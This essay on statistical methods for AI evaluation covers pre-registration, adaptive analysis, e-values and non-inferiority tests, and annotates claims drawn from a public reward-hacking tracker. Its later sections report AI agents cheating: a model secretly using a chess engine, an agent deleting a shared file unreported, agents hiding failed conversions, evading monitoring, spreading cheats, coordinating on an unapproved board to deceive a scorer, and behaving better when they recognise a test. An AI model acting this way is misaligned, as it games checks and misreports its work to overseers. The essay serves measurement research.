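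Anchoring may really differ between models and prompts, so this spread doesn't measure false positives. If there were no effect in any version, a valid test at the 5% level would still give a significant result in about 120 of the 2,430.

Vaccaro proposes a template for pre-registration in which researchers fix the following before they collect data:

- the exact model version, the access date, the sampling settings and the limits on tokens, time and retries
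- the full text of every prompt, including the prompt and version of any LLM judge
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting the result
- the treatment of refusals and malformed answers
- every model and prompt variant in a robustness check, with a commitment to report them all

Researchers also disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests, label each analysis as confirmatory or exploratory, and confirm that data collection has not begun. A study run in stages may change its design if the plan contains the rule for doing so, such as switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

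Horton and colleagues argued that pre-registration has little benefit "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment". Vaccaro replies that low cost makes pre-registration necessary, because expense no longer discourages researchers from searching for favorable results. This is a good answer to accidental selection, but a weaker one to someone who runs the whole study, registers the version that worked and leaves out the pilot tests. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie, but expects the registration record to make lying riskier.

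Publishing the code lets others repeat the final version of the experiment but doesn't reveal the earlier versions. Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarks less exposed to comparisons chosen after the results are seen, because their questions and metrics are fixed. But evaluators can still vary the prompt format, the temperature and the number of attempts, so the comparison of A and B is exposed to much the same problem.

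### Hypotheses that a computer can evaluate

A written plan can still leave room for choice. *Improving Transparency, Falsifiability, and Rigour by Making Hypothesis Tests Machine Readable* (Lakens and DeBruine, 2020) uses one of DeBruine's studies as an example. The study tested whether people behave more generously towards faces that resemble their own, using two measures, trust and reciprocation. Only trust showed an effect, and the original paper did not specify whether an effect on one measure was enough to support the hypothesis.

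Their software, scienceverse, stores the hypothesis, the analysis code and the decision rules in one structured file. A rule for A and B could look like this:

    analysis:      clustered paired test, 95% interval for A − B
    corroborated:  lower bound above 0 and upper bound above 2 points
    falsified:     upper bound below 2 points
    inconclusive:  anything else

The evaluator chooses the 2 points as the smallest difference that matters. With the clustered standard error from the earlier example, the interval runs from −1.5 to 11.5 points, so the verdict is "inconclusive". If the file named the test that ignores passages, the interval would run from 0.6 to 9.4 points and the verdict would be "corroborated". The evaluator can't switch between the two tests without changing the file.

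The same file and data always produce the same verdict, so a reviewer can rerun the planned analysis instead of comparing two documents by eye. The software can also apply the rules to simulated data and count the verdicts. An evaluator could use data simulated from equally good models to measure the false-positive rate of the whole procedure, including any choice the code makes between formats.

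Lakens and DeBruine warn that a machine-readable hypothesis may still be illogical or statistically wrong. The format also doesn't show when a hypothesis was written. They wrote their example file for a study published in 2002, long after its results were known, and it works just as well as one written beforehand.

### Counting rounds of data-dependent queries

If one program both explores the data and tests the result, a static analysis can detect how the later steps depend on the earlier ones. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis*, which first appeared at a programming-languages conference in 2024, built a tool called AdaptFun for this. It deals with queries, which are requests for an average over the data, such as a model's accuracy. Queries belong to the same round if none depends on another's answer:

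    for each of five formats f:
        gap[f] := average of A − B in format f             (round 1)
    best := the format with the largest gap
    result := average of A − B on the hardest questions,
              in format best                               (round 2)

This program makes six queries in two rounds. To count rounds, AdaptFun builds a graph in which each point is an assignment and each arrow means that one value may affect another, directly or through an "if" or a loop. It also calculates a limit on how often each assignment can run. The number of rounds is the largest number of queries on any path through the graph that respects those limits.

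The count matters because the possible error grows much faster once queries depend on earlier answers. For *k* queries on *n* observations, theorems from earlier work give these bounds:

| Rounds | How the program gets its answers | Largest error grows like |
|---|---|---|
| One | Plain averages | √(log *k*) / √*n* |
| Two or more | Plain averages | √*k* / √*n* |
| Two or more | Averages with calibrated random noise | ⁴√*k* / √*n* |
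| *r*, known in advance | A method chosen to suit *r* | *r* × √(log *k*) / √*n* |

The random answers above show the jump from the first row to the second. The best single set scored about 6 points too high, but the majority vote, which used the scores of all 100 sets, scored 14 points too high.

An analyst who knows the number of rounds can choose a suitable protection. With few rounds, splitting the data and using a fresh part for each round is usually best. With many rounds, adding noise to every answer tends to work better because it limits how much the analyst can learn about the sample's quirks. In tests on 17 data analyses, a rough rule based on AdaptFun's estimates picked the most accurate method in most cases.

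Liu, Qu and colleagues proved that AdaptFun never underestimates the number of rounds, but it can overestimate it. For one loop whose two branches alternate, it reports 1 + 2*k* rounds when the true number is 1 + *k*. It analysed a 502-line program in under two seconds but took about 85 minutes on a 46-line one. It failed to finish on three programs with several nested loops, though a coarser version handled all three.

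The error bounds require independent observations, so for A and B each passage would have to count as one observation. They also require the analyst to see the data only through the protected queries. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) gives an algorithm that checks answers against held-out data. For a strict guarantee over two rounds, with an error of at most 5 points and a 5% chance of failure, the algorithm specifies a sample size of about five million. This worst-case figure is ten thousand times the size of the benchmark in the example.

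AdaptFun also can't track a choice that the evaluator makes outside the program. If the evaluator prints the five gaps, reads them and types the name of the best format into a new program, that program has only one round.

### Testing while the results come in

Early stopping is the only kind of selection that a different test can make harmless. The test uses an e-value, a nonnegative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair when that hypothesis is true.

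For A and B, the evaluator can start with 1 unit of money and bet on each question where the models disagree. If the models are equally good, A wins half of these. Staking a fifth of the money on A each time gives:

    money × 1.2 if A wins,  money × 0.8 if B wins
    expected factor if the models are equal = ½ × 1.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 1

If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality). The evaluator can therefore check after every question and reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as the money reaches 20. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) notes that any reason for stopping is allowed, including an instruction from a boss.

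This freedom makes it harder to reject the null hypothesis. After A's 75 wins and 50 losses, the money is 1.2⁷⁵ × 0.8⁵⁰, or about 12.4. The evaluator can't reject the null hypothesis unless the money passed 20 along the way, although the ordinary p-value is 0.025. No other fixed stake would have ended higher. Betting only on A makes this a one-sided test. In a two-sided test that starts with half the money on each model, the evaluator ends with about 6.2.

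*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the threshold of 1/α is stricter than necessary when the number of questions is limited. An evaluator who commits to a maximum number of observations can use a lower threshold and still stop early, but loses the guarantee by continuing past the maximum.

*Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) takes published results for 395 language models and applies methods that allow constant monitoring. In a simulation with six tied models, two standard methods had error rates of only 3.3% and 3.6% when the researchers checked the results once, at a planned time, but monitoring pushed those rates too high. Halfway through MMLU, the new method had confirmed half of the 190 pairwise orderings among the top twenty models. Deciding which of the 395 models belonged in the top three took 6.2% of the full evaluation, because most models were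 far from the cutoff and their evaluations could stop early.

The guarantee for A and B requires that the evaluator set each stake before seeing the answer, and that the next disagreement be equally likely to favour either model, whatever the earlier results were. A program could check the first condition with the kind of dependency analysis that AdaptFun uses. Shared passages can break the second condition. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) handles similar groups by betting once per group and warns that shuffling the order doesn't remove the dependence. If the disagreements make up 25 whole passages, 15 for A and 10 for B, the money ends at only 1.7 with one bet per passage.

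*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends Bayesian methods for language model evaluations, on the principle that Bayesian conclusions don't depend on when data collection ended. But according to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Bayes factors (a Bayesian measure of evidence) are unaffected by stopping rules only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses.

E-values don't protect against choosing which comparison to report after seeing the results. If the evaluator computes a separate e-value for each of five prompt formats and reports only the largest, the chance of a false positive can be as high as 25%. The average of the five is a valid e-value, however strongly they are correlated, but the evaluator has to include all five.

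### Choices that leave no trace in the code

StatWhy, Tacet and AdaptFun can't detect tests in a deleted file. If the evaluator tried the five formats there, the final script may contain only the line "format = 4", which doesn't show how the evaluator chose that format.

Leaving runs out of the log has the same effect. If an evaluator runs A three times and saves only the best run, the saved file has one score per question and looks complete. An e-value computed from it is invalid too, because the evaluator chose the bets after seeing how they turned out.

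If twenty teams each test one idea of their own on the same public results, each team's code accurately shows one test, and nobody has hidden anything. But if none of the ideas has a real effect and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one team will find a significant result at the 5% level. Later teams may also have chosen their ideas after reading the earlier papers, which Liu, Qu and colleagues count as a form of adaptivity.

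### Dated plans, run logs and held-back questions

Evidence from outside the program can fill some of these gaps. A public registry such as OSF Registries gives a plan a date that the evaluator can't change. The date shows that the plan existed by then, but the results may have existed too. The evidence is stronger if the plan is older than something the evaluator needed to produce the results, such as the questions or the public release of the model, although the model's developer will have had access before the release. An evaluator could also register several plans and cite only the one that succeeded, so readers need to be able to find them all.

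Some journals offer Registered Reports, in which reviewers accept a study based on its plan before the researchers collect data. This removes much of the incentive to search for a significant result, because the journal has already agreed in principle to publish. Lakens and DeBruine suggest attaching a machine-readable hypothesis at that stage, then adding the data to the same file and running it.

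A complete run log gives the number of attempts needed for a Bonferroni correction. Each entry can include a code computed from the previous entry, which makes it possible to detect entries that were later removed, but not runs that were never logged. A log kept by someone other than the evaluator is better evidence. For example, Chatbot Arena has a record of every contest, and a company that sells access to a model has a record of every request. But neither covers an open-weight model that the evaluator runs privately, and no log of runs shows which results the evaluator looked at before choosing a comparison.

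Testing on held-back questions returns the false-positive rate to 5% even when nobody can count the attempts. The evaluator could choose a prompt format using 50 of the 100 passages and then test A and B once on the other 50. Luck on the first 50 passages doesn't carry over, however many formats the evaluator tried. The split has to be by passage, because results on questions about the same passage could be correlated.

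Testing on half the questions lowers power. If answers are independent, the chance of detecting a true lead of 5 points falls from 61% to about 35%. A Bonferroni correction for five formats on all 500 questions gives about 37%, so the two methods have similar power here, but the correction relies on an honest count of the formats tried.

An evaluator who holds both halves can still look at the second half early, so it is safer for another organisation to keep the held-back questions and run the test. Readers then have to trust that organisation to keep the questions secret and report every submission. Once a developer has revised the model in response to a score on the held-back questions, those questions have become part of the tuning data, and the next claim needs new ones.

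## Annotating the claims in a safety evaluation report

A claim that A beats B needs evidence of a difference. Safety reports often make other kinds of claim, such as that a harmful behaviour is rare or that a new model is no worse than the one it replaces. The same data can be strong evidence for one kind of claim and weak evidence for another.

In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had to beat a strong chess program and could secretly get its moves from a chess engine. The prompt said the test measured "your ability to play chess". The model used the engine in all 20 attempts and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself, the model used the engine in none of five attempts.

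If the attempts are independent, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.00002, so the definition almost certainly changed the behaviour. But the five attempts are weak evidence that the behaviour is now rare, because a model that used the engine 45% of the time would still have a 5% chance of avoiding it five times in a row.

### Claims that a new model is no worse

Suppose a developer tests an old and a new model on the same 300 independent scenarios. The old model fails 6 and the new one 12. Two of these failures are on the same scenarios, so the new model alone fails 10 and the old model alone fails 4. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.18, and the developer reports no significant increase in failures. But the failure rate in the sample doubled, and the data are compatible with a true increase of about 4 percentage points.

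A developer who wants to report "no significant difference" can make that result more likely by running fewer scenarios, because the lower statistical power makes it harder to show that A beats B.

A non-inferiority test removes this incentive by reversing the null hypothesis. The evaluator first fixes a margin δ, the smallest increase in the failure rate that would be unacceptable. The null hypothesis is that the new model is worse by at least that much:

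    null hypothesis:  new rate − old rate ≥ δ
    reject at 5% if:  observed difference + 1.645 × standard error < δ

In the example, the observed difference is 2 points and its standard error is about 1.24 points, so the left side of the inequality is 4.0 points. This exceeds the margin of 1 point, so the developer can't claim that the new model is no worse. If the two models were equally safe and disagreed about as often as they do here, the developer would need roughly 2,900 scenarios for an 80% chance of passing.

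An equivalence test suits a claim that a cheaper version of a model behaves like the version the developer tested. The evaluator runs one non-inferiority test in each direction and claims equivalence only if both reject, which is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between −δ and δ. Because both tests must reject, neither needs a Bonferroni correction.

The developer has to set the margin before seeing the results. A developer who has already seen the figure of 4.0 could choose a margin of 5 points and pass. Even when the margin is set in advance, small losses can add up over several releases. If each model may be up to 1 point worse than its predecessor, the tenth successor could be almost 10 points worse than the original, even though every claim was true. Comparing each release with the same reference model prevents this.

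StatWhy's contracts fit non-inferiority tests badly. Its rule for one-tailed tests would require the analyst to declare that the new model can't be worse by more than the margin, which is the claim being tested. Tacet's three tests all take equality as the null hypothesis, so they can't include a margin. Lakens and DeBruine's machine-readable decision rules could easily express one.

### What zero failures can show

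The other common safety claim is that a failure is rare, and the best evidence an evaluator can hope for is a test with no failures at all. If each run fails with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For 300 runs:

    (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05
    p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.010

The evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same bound. A bound of 0.1% would require about 3,000 independent runs.

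Now suppose the 300 runs are 30 runs of each of 10 scenarios, and the model always does the same thing in a given scenario. Repeating a scenario adds nothing, so the evaluator has 10 observations:

    p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

The failure rate could be as high as 26% on scenarios of this kind. Real models usually fall between these extremes. If each scenario has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution, the upper bound is about 2.2% when the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.1, and about 7.4% when it is 0.5.

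The 300 successes contain no information about which of these figures is right, because estimating the correlation requires some runs to fail and none did. Miller's clustered standard error and the naive one are both zero. The evaluator has to either declare the correlation or estimate it from other tests in which similar models did fail.

We can assume less if we claim only that the average failure rate on these 10 scenarios is below 1%, with the same 95% confidence. That claim requires only that the runs be independent once the scenario is fixed. An annotation that gives only "0 failures in 300 runs, upper bound 1%" leaves out whether the claim also covers other scenarios.

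### Cheating rates on Gray Swan's tracker

The AI testing company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks covers reward hacking, in which an AI agent satisfies the checks on a task by cheating. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data.

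The 20 models' scores range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 25 scenarios belong to 11 environments and that each model attempts each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, the agent must free up space in a shared store of build files. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

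The total number of runs per model is unknown. The design can't be just 125 equally weighted runs (25 times five), because every score would then be a multiple of 0.8%, and the published scores include 1.1% and 4.1%. Some scenarios probably have several variants.

The one published interval that Faisal quotes, 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%, doesn't show whether the calculation allowed for the grouping of runs by scenario. If it is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as one from 140 independent runs. That width could come from a test with about 140 runs if the calculation ignored the grouping, or from a much larger test if it allowed for it.

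Some comparisons are clear even without the run counts. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score of 62.8% over 25 scenarios adds up to 15.7 scenarios' worth of cheating, so it must have cheated in at least 16. GPT-6.2 Astra's score adds up to only 0.2. If scenarios are the independent units and Gemini's cheating was concentrated in as few of them as possible, the sign-flip test from Tacet gives a p-value of about 0.00003. This is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00026 for all 190 pairs of the twenty models, so the difference is significant even if someone picked this pair from the finished table.

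GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 8.0%, is harder to assess. Neon's cheating adds up to two scenarios' worth, and the average doesn't show how it was spread:

| Possible pattern behind 0.8% and 8.0% | Sign-flip p-value |
|---|---|
| Neon cheats in every run of two scenarios, Astra in a fifth of the runs of a third | 0.50 |
| Neon cheats in a fifth of the runs of ten scenarios, Astra in a fifth of the runs of an eleventh | 0.012 |

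Both patterns would produce the published scores. In the first, the tracker would have found two situations in which Neon cheats. That is useful, but it gives little information about how often Neon would cheat in new situations.

Two other models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, tied at 4.1%, but a tie is not evidence of equivalence. If both scores have the precision of the published interval and their errors are unrelated, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −3.9 to 3.9 points. The data would then support equivalence only with a margin of about 4 points, nearly as large as the cheating rate. Pairing the scenarios might narrow the interval, but the two averages are not enough to estimate by how much.

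A perfect score would not have shown that cheating is very rare, either. If a model behaves the same way every time it meets a scenario, no cheating in 25 independent scenarios gives an upper bound of 11% on the cheating rate. The bound rises to 24% if the 11 environments are the independent units.

### A full annotation of one comparison

The claim "GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less often than Gemini 4 Neon" needs the following lines. The last column compares each line with the scores and design details above.

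| Line | Statement | Kind | Do the published details settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimand | The difference in average cheating rate over scenarios of this kind, all weighted equally | Declared | Partly: they give the average but name no wider class of scenarios |
| Unit | The code averages the runs within each scenario before testing | Proved | Partly: the score is an average over scenarios, but the code could confirm the order of steps |
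| Clusters, in the code | The test allows for dependence within each environment | Proved, if the environments are labelled correctly | No |
| Clusters, in the world | The 11 environments are independent of one another | Declared | No |
| Pairing | Both models met the same variants equally often | Tested, by matching the rows | No |
| Sample size | 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs per variant | Tested, by counting the rows | Partly: the number of variants is missing |
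| Isolation | No run could read or change another run's work | Tested, if complete activity logs exist | No |
| Family | The correction covers all 190 pairs | Proved for the code, declared for any tests outside it | Partly: they give the number of models |
| Date of choice | The analyst picked this pair after seeing the scores | Declared | Yes, for anyone who takes the pair from the published table |
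| Judge error | The method for detecting cheating makes the same errors on both models | Tested, if humans have marked some runs | No |
| Deployment | The scenarios represent the work that users will give the models | Declared | No |
| Recognition | The models behave as they would outside a test | Declared, with some evidence possible | No |

Gray Swan could settle most of the open lines marked "proved" or "tested" from its own code and logs. According to Faisal, the company also publishes results for each environment, which a reader could use to run the sign-flip test with environments as the units.

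That test would have the same problem as the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. With 11 environments, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2¹¹, or about 0.001. This is above the threshold of 0.00026 for 190 pairs, so not even the comparison between the best and worst models could pass. If an evaluator had registered only the comparison between Astra and Neon before the test, the threshold would be 0.05.

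The isolation line matters because agents can influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 pre-registered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from spreading, as 34% of agents cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject one.

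If agents share a record of their work, one early cheat can lead to dozens more, so it is safer to treat the network, rather than each agent, as the unit of analysis. An evaluator can also be wrong in declaring that runs are isolated. Faisal recounts that, in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board during a cybersecurity benchmark. Many of the messages were about how to deceive the automatic scorer. An evaluator could detect this dependence from a log of the agents' network traffic, but not from the number of agents.

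### Errors in detecting cheating

A low cheating rate is sensitive to false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of honest runs, a model that never cheats scores 1%, which is worse than GPT-6.2 Astra's published 0.8%. For a true cheating rate *r*:

    expected score = r × (share of cheats the judge catches)
                   + (1 − r) × (share of honest runs it flags)

The formula for zero failures also applies to the judge. To show that the judge's false-alarm rate is below 0.8%, someone would have to check 373 independent honest runs and find no false alarms. Arawjo's minimum of 15 human marks may be enough to start correcting a judge, but it is far too few to show that the rate is this low.

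Missed cheats matter more when the judge catches one model's cheats more easily than another's. If there were no false alarms, the judge would have to catch Neon's cheats ten times as often as Astra's for the two models to have the same true cheating rate. That seems unlikely for a judge that works reasonably well, but a smaller imbalance could easily explain the gap between 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1%.

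*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on programming tasks: hidden tests, a check for edits to the test files, and an LLM judge. It checked all three against human review. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added very little. By contrast, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) treats both human inspection and LLM judges as potentially unreliable. It plants detectable opportunities to cheat in its tasks, so a program can identify when an agent takes one.

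Planting the cheats makes the judge-error line much easier to test. But it also narrows the estimand to cheats someone thought of in advance, so a model that invents its own cheats could go undetected.

No method of detection can resolve a disagreement about what counts as cheating. In the chess experiment, everyone can see that the model used the engine. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably take "your ability" to include them. This argument defends the use of the engine better than it defends the model's silence afterwards. An annotation should therefore quote the rule the judge applied and the instructions the agent received. Without them, two reports could give different rates for "cheating" and both be correct.

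### Whether the scenarios represent deployment

Even with a perfect judge, the tracker measures behaviour only in the chosen scenarios. It weights all 25 equally, and few users' work has the same mix. If a model cheats in 40% of runs of the build-file scenario and never in the others, its score is 1.6%. For a user who spends half their time on such tasks, the cheating rate would be 20%.

A program can recalculate the average with different weights if it has the results for each scenario. It can't work out the right weights from the test data, because the weights depend on what users do. The evaluator also has to decide whether any scenarios are missing, since nobody can tell that from a log of the existing ones.

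One alternative is to study real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for Transluce, which researches AI behaviour, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one it failed to convert.

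If the sessions were independent, the 95% interval around 2% would run from about 1.7% to 2.3%. But sessions from the same user or project may be correlated. The sessions are also not a random sample of all coding work, since some came from a public dataset and others from Transluce's own use of coding agents. Paired comparisons between models are difficult with real sessions, because two models rarely get the same task from the same user at the same stage of a project. Scenarios built for a test avoid this problem, but real sessions are better evidence of how often a failure happens in practice. A report that uses both should annotate their results as separate claims.

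### Models that recognise a test

A realistic scenario can still produce a wrong result if the model can tell it is a test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this ability, called evaluation awareness, as one of three main limitations of testing a model only shortly before its release.

The effect on a reported rate can be large. Suppose a model would cheat in 8% of real tasks, but it recognises 90% of test scenarios and never cheats in those:

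    expected score in the test = 0.10 × 8% = 0.8%

The measured rate would be a tenth of the true rate. This example is invented, and the tracker's scores are not evidence that any model behaves this way. But a model that cheats in 0.8% of all tasks would get the same score as one that cheats in 8% of the tasks it classifies as real.

More runs can't correct the error. They make the 0.8% estimate more precise and lower the upper bound on the failure rate when no failures are observed, but both figures describe behaviour only under test conditions. The data are sampled from the wrong population, so the precondition in belief Hoare logic fails however carefully the analyst accounts for clusters.

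Logs can provide partial evidence of whether recognising a test affects how often the model cheats. An evaluator can count the runs in which the model writes that it suspects a test, and compare cheating rates with and without such remarks. The evaluator can also remove obvious signs of a test from a random half of the scenarios and compare the cheating rates in the two halves. A large difference would show that recognition matters. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or recognise both versions as tests. A claim that the difference is negligible needs an equivalence test with its own margin.

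Apollo Research argues that outside testers should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It also points out that some of the most serious risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before the final version exists. The estimand should therefore specify the model's version, its stage of development, and the controls in place during the test.

### What reporting standards request

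McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people misuse chemistry or biology. Its checklist covers several lines of the annotation above:

- the number of items, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty
- the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test
- whether anyone compared an automatic grader with human graders or with other automatic graders
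- the results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out
- the conditions that would falsify the report's conclusions, and whether the developer pre-registered them

A developer could state a margin under the last two items, for example by writing that a failure rate above 1% would falsify the safety claim. However, the summary checklist has no line for dependence between test items, pairing or the number of comparisons. A report could satisfy the line on uncertainty by giving 300 runs and an upper bound of 1%, even if the runs came from 10 scenarios. McCaslin and colleagues state that the standard addresses the quality of reporting, not of the evaluation.

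In its guide to automated testing, *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union) tells evaluators to specify in advance what they are testing for, to use power analysis when judging whether a benchmark has enough items, and to validate automatic grading against human judgements on a representative sample. If evaluators adjust prompts or grading rules, they should document each change and its effect on the results. That record would help a reader count the versions an evaluator tried.

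The guide also recommends test conditions that reflect real use as far as is practical. But it does not cover agentic evaluations, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, or the interpretation of results. This excludes Gray Swan's cheating rates, which come from agentic tests of how likely a model is to cheat, and the choice of a safety margin, which is a matter of interpretation.

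Medicine has worked on these problems for longer. CONSORT is the main guideline for reporting randomised clinical trials. Its extension for non-inferiority and equivalence trials calls for authors to report the margin and why they chose it. Another extension, for trials that assign whole groups such as hospitals to a treatment, calls for the number of groups and the correlation within them. Under the 2025 revision of the main guideline, authors also state where readers can find the statistical analysis plan.

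An AI standard could adopt all of these lines with few changes. The correlation between runs of one scenario would be especially useful, because an evaluator who later sees zero failures on a similar test could use it to calculate a realistic upper bound on the failure rate. A clinical guideline can't supply a line for evaluation awareness, because a drug doesn't detect a trial and change its effects, though patients may behave differently when they know they are in one.

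### When a checklist becomes a score

The number of lines marked "proved" is a poor measure of an evaluation's quality, but readers may take a report with ten for a better evaluation than one with four. An evaluator can easily add proved lines, for example by confirming that percentages lie between 0 and 100. Ranking reports this way would also place an evaluator who declares that the scenarios may not represent deployment below one who never mentions it.

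This danger also applies to existing standards. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM partly as a rubric for scoring model reports, and a developer could advertise a high score as a sign of safety, although the standard measures only disclosure.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a similar complaint about AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for independent testing. "Independence" here means freedom from conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard makes captured evaluations look independent. According to the paper, the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could comply and still have reasons to please a developer.

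This is a good argument against certificates that reduce several facts to a pass or a fail, but a weaker one against publishing the facts. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A reader can weigh both facts if they are published, whereas a line reading "independent: yes" would hide the private sales.

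Disclosure also lets outsiders find problems that nobody thought to put on a checklist. NIST gives the example of SWE-bench, whose repository hosts logs of leaderboard submissions. After someone discovered that agents could exploit the history of changes stored with the code, other people used the logs to assess how the loophole had affected the results.

Private scenarios make this harder, and evaluators have good reasons to keep them private. NIST suggests releasing data on a representative subset of tasks, or at least the test settings and the method of reviewing transcripts for cheating. McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing sensitive details to an independent third party and publishing that party's statement. An annotation citing the statement would record who checked the condition and what they saw.

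Machine-readable annotations probably make it easier for someone to add up the labels. But publishers can leave out the total and have the software list missing lines, so that leaving a line out doesn't look better than filling it in honestly. Readers can then change a condition they doubt and recalculate the result. With the run-level data from Gray Swan's tracker, for instance, someone who thinks scenarios in one environment are too similar to count separately could change the cluster line from "scenario" to "environment" and see which of the 190 comparisons still hold.
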